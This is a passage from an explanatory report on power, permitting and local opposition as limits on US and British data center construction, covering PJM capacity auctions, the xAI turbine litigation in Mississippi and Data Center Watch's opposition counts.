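PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that begins in June, then adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short only once in ten years. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price, as do customers willing to cut their demand on request. PJM counts only the output it can rely on from each plant when the system is under most strain, which is less than the plant's full rating. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and all accepted offers get the same price. Companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

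Because every seller gets the same price, a little extra demand can be very expensive. Suppose plants offer 90 megawatts at $30 per megawatt per day and another 20 at $300. If the region needs 90 megawatts, it pays $2,700 a day. If it needs 95, it pays $300 for every megawatt, or $28,500 a day, so about 6% more demand raises the bill more than tenfold.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that something like this happened in PJM. The reserve in the table is the supply PJM secured beyond forecast peak demand.

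| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | PJM's estimate without a price cap | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50.00 | no cap in force | 19.9% |
| 2023 | $34.13 | no cap in force | 20.3% |
| 2024 | $28.92 | no cap in force | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | no cap in force | 18.5% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 14.7% |

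The last three prices are all at a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators. The price fell slightly in the latest auction, in July 2026, because the cap was lower, not because supply had eased. PJM secured 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard required in that auction, after a shortfall of about 6,500 megawatts in the previous auction. According to PJM (2026), these are the only two auctions in its history in which the whole region fell short. The next auction is due in December 2026.

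### What a one-gigawatt campus would pay

PJM requires 0.94 megawatts of reliable capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a campus peaking at one gigawatt would cost about $112 million a year. At the price set for 2024, it would have cost about $10 million.

A capacity charge of a hundred million dollars a year is small compared with the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center. In a cost model by Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries, reported by TechTarget, a one-gigawatt facility on the ground costs about $15.9 billion over its first five years. Five years of capacity would come to less than 4% of that at the latest price, or about 6% at the uncapped price. A developer would readily pay this to open a year earlier, so the capacity price is unlikely to stop a project.

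The higher price has also brought very little new supply. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed 525 megawatts in July, about 0.4% of the capacity that PJM bought in the auction. PJM estimated that without the cap it would have paid another $13.3 billion and secured only 77 megawatts more. Almost every plant available for 2028 had already sold its capacity. The estimate assumes that sellers would have made the same offers without the cap. PJM acknowledges that a price cap can discourage investment, so an uncapped market might have attracted more plants over several years.

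A data center may still be able to connect to the grid in a region that is short of power. With a smaller reserve, PJM can still serve everyone on most days, but the risk of shortages during extreme weather is greater. It is drafting rules that would let large loads connect if they operate flexibly when supply is tight. The physical shortage is therefore more likely to delay a campus or lead to conditions on its power than to price it out.

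PJM also plans a one-off emergency purchase to fill the gap, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. It had hoped to start in September 2026, but federal regulators suspended the plan for five months to settle some of its terms. PJM now wants to start on March 1, 2027, and will recalculate the shortfall first, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink from about 6,800 megawatts to 630 because utilities have cut their forecasts of large loads, according to Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

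If they are right, more than 90% of the shortfall would disappear without any new power plants, which would be strong evidence that PJM had measured the shortage against inflated forecasts. But the July price was based on the older forecasts, and even a smaller shortfall would leave PJM with no spare capacity for the growth it expects after 2028.

### Why high prices bring few new plants

An investor who builds a gas plant needs income for decades, but a PJM auction fixes the price for one year. PJM held the July auction only 23 months before the year it covers, and a new plant takes much longer to build. Lahvis and colleagues add that nobody knows how fast data center demand will grow or what rules will govern future auctions, so a high price now is weak evidence of a high price in 2035.

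Plants have also become far more expensive to build. Efficient gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 had reported costs of $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt, but by early 2026 some estimates for new projects had reached about $3,000. At PJM's cap, a typical new plant would receive about $94 a year per kilowatt of its full rating. That would recover 7 to 8% of the building cost each year at the older prices, but only about 3% at $3,000. The owner would have to earn the rest by selling electricity.

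Much of the delay comes from waiting for turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all three have long backlogs. They charge customers to reserve a place in line and charge more for early delivery. They plan to increase production, but cautiously, because earlier booms left them with too many factories. In 2023, the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy estimated the full lead time for a gas plant, up to the start of operation, at 40 to 54 months. By 2025, the research group GridLab found that utilities often couldn't bring an efficient new plant into service before 2030, which implies a lead time of at least 60 months.

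These figures suggest that it takes about five years to get and install a large gas turbine, possibly more for a buyer who joins the line now. TechTarget's article on orbital computing puts generator lead times at "approaching a decade", which is too high for large gas turbines. The article uses the phrase to introduce an argument by Patrick Bowen, chief executive of the optical processor developer Neurophos, that SpaceX needs to be faster than data centers on the ground, but not cheaper.

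The claim is closer to the truth for a whole power plant that sells to the grid. Gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to connection agreement, according to a 2026 study that Lahvis and colleagues cite. Construction could easily bring the total to ten years. Most of the 7.4 years went on studies and paperwork under a process that PJM has since replaced, and a data center that installs turbines for its own use can avoid much of it.

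Under its new process, PJM groups projects together and asks developers for larger deposits as the studies proceed. Developers submitted 811 projects with about 220 gigawatts of capacity in the first round, so they still want to build. Many of these projects will still need state and local permits. When developers asked PJM for more time on power projects between 2023 and 2025, they cited permits for 29% of the projects and supply chains for 23%. A data center can open within two or three years, but planning and permitting alone take at least three and a half years for a conventional power plant and between two and eight years for solar farms and batteries.

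### Lines and transformers

A new power plant is of little use to a data center if the lines between them are full. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, put this into a formula for how much generating capacity a new load requires:

needed capacity = average load × the larger of 1 / (*d* × *f*) and 1 / (*d* × *l* × *c*)

Here *d* is the share of a plant's output that the network can deliver to the data center, *f* is the plant's average output as a share of its rating, *c* is the share that planners can rely on at the peak, and *l* is the data center's average draw divided by its highest draw. The first fraction ensures enough energy over the year, and the second ensures enough power at the worst moment.

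Suppose a campus draws 800 megawatts on average and 1,000 at its peak, so *l* is 0.8. If planners can rely on 80% of a gas plant's rating and the network can deliver all its output, the campus needs 1,250 megawatts of gas capacity. A solar farm might average 25% of its rating, but planners might rely on only 10% at the peak. The campus would need 3,200 megawatts of solar panels to meet its average demand and 10,000 to cover its peak, unless batteries or other plants filled the gap. If congested lines let through only 80% of the output, each of these capacities would rise by a quarter.

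The IEA warns that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build, according to TechTarget. The Belfer Center puts major upgrades at seven to 10 years. Even the shorter IEA figure is twice the time it takes to build a large data center.

PJM limits how much capacity each part of its region can import, based on the lines it expects to have. Because some upgrades were behind schedule, it had to change those limits significantly for the July auction in Dominion's territory, which includes northern Virginia, and in parts of the Mid-Atlantic. When an area reaches its import limit, capacity there normally becomes more expensive, but this time every area paid the same capped price because the whole region was short of capacity. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price would have reached $777 per megawatt-day around Chicago and $555 elsewhere, including Dominion's territory.

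Every new line, power plant and data center also needs transformers, which raise or lower voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that control circuits and cut off faults. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, so a developer whose transformer is late can't simply buy another. Data centers, power plants and utilities compete for this equipment. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes its previous auction shortfall to a surge in data center load combined with "the realities of global supply chain friction".

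### Chips waiting for power

If power is as scarce as orbital companies suggest, some chips should already be sitting unused. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. His statement is good evidence that the problem exists, since it was awkward for him to admit, but it doesn't show how many chips were waiting or for how long.

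In April 2026, Philip Johnston of Starcloud predicted in an NPR report, republished by Michigan Public, that chips would be left in warehouses within six months. According to Nadella, at least one company had idle chips months earlier, so the problem was not new, but an industry-wide glut remains unconfirmed. In an article published after mid-July, Bowen still told TechTarget only that companies would soon be unable to switch on their GPUs, even if the chips were free.

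Other evidence shows that many data centers were getting power. Worldwide electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025, and large loads in Dominion's territory exceeded PJM's forecast that summer. NERC found that some large loads are connecting later than requested. A power shortage could explain the delays, but so could late construction or overly optimistic requests.

Idle chips are expensive, so companies have a strong reason not to leave them in warehouses. A company that expects a site to get power late can delay delivery, send the chips to another site or pay for temporary generators. A power shortage would then show up as fewer chip orders or more expensive electricity, and the warehouses might stay nearly empty even if the grid were holding the industry back.

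### How the costs reach household bills

A household's bill covers electricity, a share of the capacity its supplier has to buy, and transmission and local lines. Auction results reach customers late because each price takes effect in June of the year it covers. The jump to $269.92 took effect in June 2025, and the price set in July 2026 won't apply until June 2028. Customers whose utility owns its power plants or has long-term contracts are partly protected. New Jersey's customers are fully exposed, according to Lahvis and colleagues, because the state relies on PJM's markets. Their average bills rose by about 17 to 20% in 2025.

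The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, breaks down wholesale costs across PJM for the first half of each year.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $49.21 | $72.68 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 |

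Capacity costs tripled, but electricity itself accounted for about 60% of the overall increase, and an exceptionally expensive January contributed much of that. Transmission costs hardly changed, so the long delays in building lines have not yet raised them much, but customers will start paying for many of the planned upgrades only when they are finished.

Monitoring Analytics estimated the effect of data centers by recalculating the capacity auctions without data centers' existing and forecast demand. It found that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, which is 9.7% of the total wholesale cost and more than half of the capacity cost. A household drawing 1.2 kilowatts on average would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed all of this on. The estimate leaves out any effect on electricity and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026), so the full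 effect is probably larger.

Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion of the capacity charges from the last four auctions, or 46%, to data centers. Their share was about 64% in the auction for 2025, according to figures Lahvis and colleagues report, and 38%, or $6.3 billion, in the latest one. The cap on prices limits how far new demand can raise them, so the share fell even though the data center load in PJM's forecasts nearly tripled, from 7.9 to 21.5 gigawatts. Data centers increased the cost of the auctions for 2026 and 2027 by 82% and 66%, and would have nearly quadrupled it without the cap.

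Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026), analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis, agree in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* that bills have risen by about 20%, but they mainly blame the design of PJM's auction and the way PJM models supply and demand. They rebuilt PJM's model of how much reserve it needs, and estimate that PJM's modeling errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

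The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because each estimate is based on a different change. Monitoring Analytics removed the data centers under PJM's existing rules, while SemiAnalysis left them in and corrected what it considers mistakes in those rules. When supply is tight, either change can lower the price a lot, so the two estimates overlap and can't be added together. SemiAnalysis sells its energy model to clients, and its $12 billion figure depends on its own reconstruction of PJM's system. Monitoring Analytics' estimate is better evidence of what data centers cost other customers under the rules that applied, but it doesn't show that those costs were unavoidable.

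Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction so that other customers don't pay for it. PJM has proposed something similar for its emergency purchase, dividing the costs among electricity suppliers based on the growth of large loads in each area. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* explains that state regulators and local utilities still strongly influence how wholesale costs reach retail bills. Their decisions also matter to developers, because higher bills have become a common complaint at the local hearings where developers seek permission to build.

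## The permits a data center needs on the ground

Zoning hearings take place only where local officials can refuse a project. American counties and cities divide their land into districts and list what owners may build in each. If a district allows data centers "by right", county staff must approve any project that meets the written rules. Otherwise the developer needs a discretionary approval, usually a rezoning or a special exception, and elected officials can vote it down even if the project meets every technical standard.

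### The approvals for one campus

A hypothetical 300-megawatt campus on private land in Virginia, with a grid connection and diesel generators for backup, would need most of these approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | What they examine | Time | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special exception | elected county board | location, noise, traffic, effect on neighbors | up to a year for a rezoning | state court, within 30 days |
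| Site plan | county staff | buildings, drainage, roads | months, over several rounds | state court |
| Water and sewer | local utility, sometimes the state | supply, pipe capacity, discharges | weeks, or years if new pipes are needed | varies with the permit or contract |
| Air permit | state or local regulator | emissions, pollution controls, local air quality | months, or up to a year for a major source | appeal board or court |
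| Federal environmental review | agency supplying land, money or a permit | environmental effects, alternatives | one or two years | federal court |

The times for rezoning, major air permits and federal reviews are legal limits, but an application can take longer if it is incomplete or if the developer agrees to an extension.

Virginia has no statewide zoning code, so each county and city decides where data centers can go. A state law passed in 2026 requires site assessments for large electricity users, including an assessment of how their noise would affect homes and schools within 500 feet. Once the zoning is settled, the developer submits a site plan, a set of detailed engineering drawings. Local staff check it against the rules and send back corrections, so part of the delay depends on how quickly the developer's engineers respond.

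The local utility decides whether it has enough water and sewer capacity for a data center, and a campus that discharges wastewater into a river also needs a permit to do so. A data center can open before its long-term water supply is ready, as the AI company xAI's first one did in Memphis. A local group found that it was using 1.3 million gallons of drinking water a day, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online compilation of documents. xAI broke ground on an $80 million wastewater recycling plant in August 2025, but its founder, Elon Musk, later put the plant on hold.

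The diesel generators need an air permit even though they rarely run, because regulators consider how much a site could emit in a year. In areas that meet federal air standards, a site that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year is a major source, as the civil rights group NAACP explains in its *Complaint* (2026) against xAI. The developer of a major source must show with computer models that the site won't push pollution above federal limits, and must use the best available controls. The public can comment before the regulator decides. Smaller sources go through a simpler review.

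Developers can often stay below the threshold by accepting a limit on running hours. Suppose a campus has 100 diesel generators, each emitting 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, per hour. If each ran 500 hours a year, they would emit 1,000 tons, and the campus would be a major source. A legal cap of 100 hours would reduce that to 200 tons, which is below the threshold. A campus that makes all its own power can't use this method, because its generators run day and night.

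Federal review is the step a developer can most easily avoid. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they build, fund or permit. A campus on private land may not need federal money or a federal permit, but building on federal land, taking a large federal loan or filling a wetland can trigger a review. In 2023 Congress limited shorter assessments to one year and full impact statements to two. Opponents can sue the agency, although in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review should cover.

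### Loudoun County ends approval by right

According to *Data Centers in Loudoun*, by the campaign group Piedmont Environmental Council, 162 data centers in Loudoun County had building permits in 2023, and data centers now provide 38% of the county's general fund revenue. Residents largely accepted them at first, but by 2022 companies were using by-right options on land they had bought years earlier, much of it in office and research parks near homes. Opposition grew in 2023, when Dominion said it would need four new overhead power lines, according to the D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*.

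Loudoun County supervisors began discussing new data center rules in spring 2022, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Board of Supervisors passes data center zoning amendments*. On March 18, 2025, they voted 7–2 to end by-right approval, under which staff had approved data centers through the site plan process. Developers now also need a special exception, which involves a staff review and public hearings before both the Planning Commission and the Board of Supervisors, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers*.

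The hearings add months, but the risk of refusal probably matters more. A company that bought suitably zoned land in 2020 could count on building there if it followed the rules. It now needs a majority of the board, and supervisors can ask for a smaller building, quieter equipment or more distance from homes before they agree. If staff reject a by-right plan, the developer can argue in court that it met the rules, but judges generally uphold a board's vote on a special exception if reasonable people could disagree about it.

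The county exempted certain applications it had accepted before February 12, 2025, from the new rules, according to *Project Plan for Data Center Standards & Locations*, a summary of the changes. So some approvals since then may reflect the old system. Requiring the supervisors to vote on each project doesn't amount to a ban, because they have a strong financial reason to keep approving data centers.

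Loudoun is now working on a second set of rules, which will also cover substations and backup power. The supervisors could vote on the rules in December 2026, but the project manager warned that the vote might slip into 2027, according to Clifton in *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*.

Two neighboring counties are also moving away from by-right approval. Fairfax County still allows data centers by right in some districts, but since September 2024 its rules have in practice required a special exception for almost all of them, as McGuireWoods noted. In June 2026, Prince William County supervisors began reviewing which data centers they allow by right in a special district created for the industry ten years earlier (Prince William County, 2026).

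### xAI builds ahead of its permits in Memphis

xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis without waiting for an air permit. The company now belongs to SpaceX, so one of the main backers of orbital data centers has direct experience of the obstacles on the ground.

In March 2024 an xAI subsidiary leased a vacant factory in southwest Memphis, next to the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown, for a data center called Colossus 1. It was running by July. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the local utility could supply 50 megawatts by August, and the region's federal power company approved another 150 in November. xAI wanted much more power, and sooner. By the NAACP's count, xAI had 16 turbines with a total capacity of about 105 megawatts in August 2024, and 35 totaling 421 megawatts by the following March.

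The county health department, which issues air permits in Memphis, considered temporary turbines "nonroad engines", a category that includes construction machinery and doesn't need the same permits as a power plant. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, about a year after the first ones arrived. The NAACP and a local group appealed. In December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal 6–1, accepting xAI's statement that it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board didn't rule on whether xAI had needed permits for them.

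### The second plant, in Southaven

In July 2025 another xAI subsidiary bought a site in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles away, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI on July 29 that its turbines would be exempt from permits if they stayed on trailers and each remained for less than 12 months. The first three turbines arrived three days later.

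There were 18 turbines by October and 27 by December, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. Only 14 of them, with 37% of the capacity, were models that xAI was fitting with catalytic equipment to remove nitrogen oxides.

The Memphis permit suggests what tighter controls can achieve. It covers 15 turbines of the same 13-megawatt model as those 14, with potential emissions of about 87 tons a year. That is about 0.45 tons per megawatt, compared with 3.4 for the Southaven fleet. The Southaven figure is the plaintiffs' estimate of what the turbines could emit, so the difference in actual emissions may be smaller.

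*xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Mississippi approved an air permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven on March 10, 2026, a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The permit came less than eight months after xAI's subsidiary bought the land. If xAI had waited for the permit, Colossus 2 would have lost at least seven months of power from the site.

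xAI still needed temporary turbines after it got the permit, because supply chain problems delayed the permanent ones. The temporary fleet grew to 69 by July 2026. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reported that on July 30 the state set a schedule to retire them all by July 2027. It also let 13 stay past their original 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. xAI said it was spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter equipment, and that it was removing the temporary turbines as it brought a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant into service.

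### When a turbine on a trailer is "mobile"

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, and the case depends largely on whether the 27 turbines named in the lawsuit count as nonroad engines. The Clean Air Act requires permits for large stationary sources of pollution but treats nonroad engines separately. An engine can't be a nonroad engine if it is subject to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) emission standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards apply to turbines above a fairly small size, which all 27 exceed. A turbine mounted on a vehicle still counts as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working.

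On this reading, it makes no difference that the turbines sit on trailers. The NAACP adds that Mississippi's federally approved air plan has no exemption for equipment that stays less than 12 months. xAI responds that the turbines are mobile and that it relied on the state regulator, which still maintains that the turbines comply with state rules.

The EPA's January 2026 changes to its turbine standards give some help to both sides. Its fact sheet, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), describes a new class of temporary stationary turbines that can stay at a site for up to 24 months with lighter monitoring. An owner can't extend that period by swapping one temporary turbine for another. The rule also exempts portable turbines that count as nonroad engines, but according to the law firm Clark Hill, this exemption can't take effect until the EPA adopts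 separate emission standards for them. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* interprets the rule the same way, although Trinity worked for xAI on the Southaven turbines. For now, a trailer-mounted turbine of this size still falls under the stationary standards.

### The case in court

In May 2026 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the data center was a matter of national security. xAI replied to the NAACP's request in August that without the plant its chatbot, Grok, "would largely cease to function", according to Benzinga (2026).

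Judge Debra Brown ruled in October that the government could join the lawsuit but couldn't end it. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law (Lin, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, finding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air plan and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

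Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling removes xAI's main defense in this court but doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. The government has appealed over its role in the lawsuit and asked a higher court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). On October 23, the government also filed a separate claim that the lawsuit can't proceed over its objection. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, still listed no decision on the injunction on November 22. By then, xAI had been drawing power from the site for more than 15 months.

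Fines alone may not deter a company as large as xAI. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. That is about 0.2% of xAI's investment in Mississippi, which the state's governor puts at $20 billion, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The total would be higher if the court found several violations. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more damaging because the computers would lose power.

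xAI did gain time by building first, but other developers may find it harder to copy. They would need a regulator willing to treat large turbines as mobile, and Brown's ruling suggests that a letter from that regulator may not protect them in federal court. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow her decision, and a future EPA rule could exempt portable turbines after all.

### Federal efforts to speed up permits

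On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on permitting for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, and for the power plants, lines and equipment that serve them. The order directed agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which let types of projects skip a detailed environmental review, and to make federal land available. It also directed the EPA to revise rules that slow construction, and the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a standard permit for work that affects streams and wetlands.

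That same week, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centers. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers listed data centers among the projects that can use an existing general permit, which covers the loss of up to half an acre of wetland or stream.

The EPA's lighter rules for temporary turbines came that month too. The agency said ordinary permitting could take longer than a customer's need for temporary power lasts. But it had proposed new turbine standards in December 2024, before Trump took office, so the executive order doesn't fully explain the change. Although the final rule is lighter on temporary turbines, it requires catalytic controls on new large turbines that run most of the time.

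The U.S. House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025. The bill would narrow environmental reviews and give opponents 150 days to sue over them, but House passage alone doesn't make it law.

These measures matter most to campuses that use federal land, affect wetlands or generate their own power. They can't remove Loudoun's special exception requirement, because counties get their zoning powers from the states. A developer with private land, a grid connection and a reluctant county board gains little from a faster federal review.

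### State laws and Britain's national route

A state can overrule its counties, as West Virginia did in 2025 with a law that exempts certain large data centers from local zoning and noise rules. Mississippi's regulator shortened xAI's permitting process through its interpretation of existing law. Virginia's 2026 law on site assessments, by contrast, adds a requirement for developers.

In England, developers normally apply to the local council for planning permission. The council has 13 weeks to decide on a major project, or 16 if it needs an environmental impact assessment, though many applicants agree to more time. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal to the national Planning Inspectorate. Opponents have six weeks to ask a court to review an approval.

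Since January 2026, developers of large data centers in England have been able to ask to use the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure, which also handles power stations and ports. If the government agrees, inspectors examine the project for up to six months and a minister decides within about six months after that, not counting the time needed to prepare the application. A cooperative council could easily be faster, so the national route is most useful where a council is likely to refuse.

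The national route can't shorten the wait for electricity, which is the only thing delaying Kao Data's campus in Harlow. Faster planning could even lengthen the connection queue if more projects get permission before the network has the capacity to supply them.

### Whether approvals are taking longer

There is no consistent record over time of how long data centers take to get approved in the US or Britain, so the trend has to be judged from individual cases and rule changes. These support Feilden's claim in some places and contradict it in others. A developer building near Ashburn faces more steps and a greater risk of refusal than in 2024, while a developer with a qualifying project in West Virginia faces fewer local rules than before.

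The legal time limits don't show how long approvals actually take, and completed cases leave out developers who gave up. In Southaven, xAI got an air permit for a power plant of more than a gigawatt in less time than most data centers take to build, but it had strong support from the state and may not be typical. Permits may therefore delay a well-supported project less than the grid does.

State support doesn't guarantee local consent. Nobody spoke in favor of the plant at the public hearing on the Southaven permit in February 2026, but the state's permit board unanimously approved the permit three weeks later.

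## Local opposition and what it stops

Opponents in Southaven lost, but those elsewhere have stopped dozens of data centers since 2024. They usually persuade a local board to refuse a rezoning, or a developer to give up before the vote. Local opposition has spread quickly, but its effect is harder to measure in megawatts than that of a full power line.

### What residents object to

Macpherson's *Community Pushback Blocks $64B in U.S. Data Centre Development* describes a survey of data center decision-makers about the objections they face. The top three were rising electricity prices, water use and grid reliability. Noise, traffic, air quality, the look of the buildings and a lack of local economic benefit ranked lower.

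In Wake County, North Carolina, where a developer withdrew its project, resident Lorraine McAvoy told local media that the cost of new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility", Fortune reported in June 2026. That complaint has some basis in PJM's region, where data centers account for a large part of the increase in capacity costs.

Water use depends on the cooling system. The cheapest way to cool a large building in a dry climate is often to evaporate water, which has to be replaced. Noise comes from generators and from fans that run day and night. Rural residents also object to losing farmland, and people near a planned gas plant worry about its exhaust.

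Residents ask what the county gets in return for tax breaks, since a data center takes a large workforce to build but far fewer people to run. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a report covering the period to March 2025, found that conservatives often object to tax abatements and people on the left to environmental damage. Among politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55% were Republicans and 45% Democrats. This doesn't show that Republicans are more hostile to data centers, because big ones tend to be in Republican states.

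Secrecy may do more harm than any of these. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* examined seven disputes in depth and found that residents complained most consistently about how developers had behaved. Local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, shell companies had hidden who would use the buildings, and developers had negotiated before the public knew of the projects. Carbon Direct, a climate consultancy now called Relae, sells developers advice on dealing with communities, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize a problem that better engagement could solve.

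### How an objection becomes a delay

Opponents usually start with letters, petitions and comments at a public hearing. A planning commission facing a crowded hearing can postpone its vote and ask for changes, as the commission in Henrico County, Virginia, did in July 2024. It cited the noise and appearance of a $500 million data center proposed by DC Blox. DC Blox withdrew the proposal in November. Three months later it announced a building one-third the size on the same property, farther from homes and on a part that needed no rezoning.

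A council can also change the rules while an application is pending. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, organized against a $1.5 billion project in June 2024. In October the city removed data centers from its zoning code, which ended the project.

If officials approve a project, opponents can sue or vote them out. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the following month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported a planned Amazon data center. In some states, residents can also collect signatures to put a project or a ban on the ballot. A moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers, stops every project in the area, including ones nobody has objected to.

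Postponed hearings may delay a project little, because the developer is already waiting for electricity. But if the county refuses the site, the developer may also lose its place in the connection queue and have to apply again elsewhere, because grid connections are generally tied to a location. Refusal does the most harm to a project that already has a firm date for its power.

### Tucson, Manassas and Port St. Lucie

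In Tucson, Arizona, the developer Beale Infrastructure asked the city to annex a 290-acre site so that its data center, Project Blue, could use city water. Residents objected to how much water and power the project would need in the desert. One council member suggested building in space instead. In August 2025, the council voted unanimously against annexation.

Beale kept the project on the same site. Pima County had already agreed to sell and rezone the land, so Beale needed the city only for water. It switched to a closed-loop cooling system that needs little water, and in December 2025 state regulators approved its power contract with the local utility. The council's vote changed the design and delayed the project but did not stop it.

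Opponents had more success against the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion project led by QTS and Compass and planned for 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. After the county approved the rezoning, campaigners filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In July 2026 QTS decided to abandon the project after the protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global.

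The developers of Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt campus planned for farmland near Port St. Lucie, Florida, tried to meet objections in advance by promising to supply their own water and to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers couldn't see them. They still lost a key planning vote in October 2025. They withdrew in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI, according to Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026). The county had expected up to $13.5 billion in investment. Heatmap counts the project as canceled after local opposition, but the timing suggests that state politics also mattered.

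### Data Center Watch's count

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025), Data Center Watch is funded by 10a Labs, a company that does research for AI and technology firms, and its reports are compiled by language models and human analysts who search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Data Center Watch sells its detailed findings, so large totals are good publicity for it.

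Data Center Watch calls a project "blocked" if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. A project is "delayed" if opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer proposes something similar at a nearby site, that counts as a new project, and the first one stays blocked.

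| Period | Announced value blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April–June 2025 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | $152 billion or $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | $68 billion | 843 |

The first total combines $18 billion in blocked projects with $46 billion in delayed ones. The figures for spring 2025 come from an unsigned online summary, *$98 Billion in Data Centers Blocked in Single Quarter*. For the whole year, Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives $152 billion in one paragraph and "at least $156 billion" in another. The difference is small, but both numbers are best read as approximate.

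If the spring figure is right, that quarter accounted for more than 60% of the 2025 total, and the other three averaged less than $20 billion each. A few very large projects can therefore sharply change a quarter's total. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 75 projects and described the increase as "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". In the next quarter, the count fell to 45 and the value nearly halved, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of opposition groups, which had doubled over the winter, hardly grew in the spring.

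Some of the earlier growth may also come from a wider search. Data Center Watch examined 28 states for its first report, and by 2026 it was finding groups in 49. Opposition has clearly increased, but probably by less than the totals have.

### How much computing the opposition stops

The announced value of blocked projects is a poor measure of lost capacity. Of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch first listed as blocked, $14 billion was a single campus that the developer Tract planned in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024 when residents opposed the rezoning. In August it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, with the mayor's support. Under Data Center Watch's rules, the $14 billion still counts as blocked, though Tract may have lost little more than a few months.

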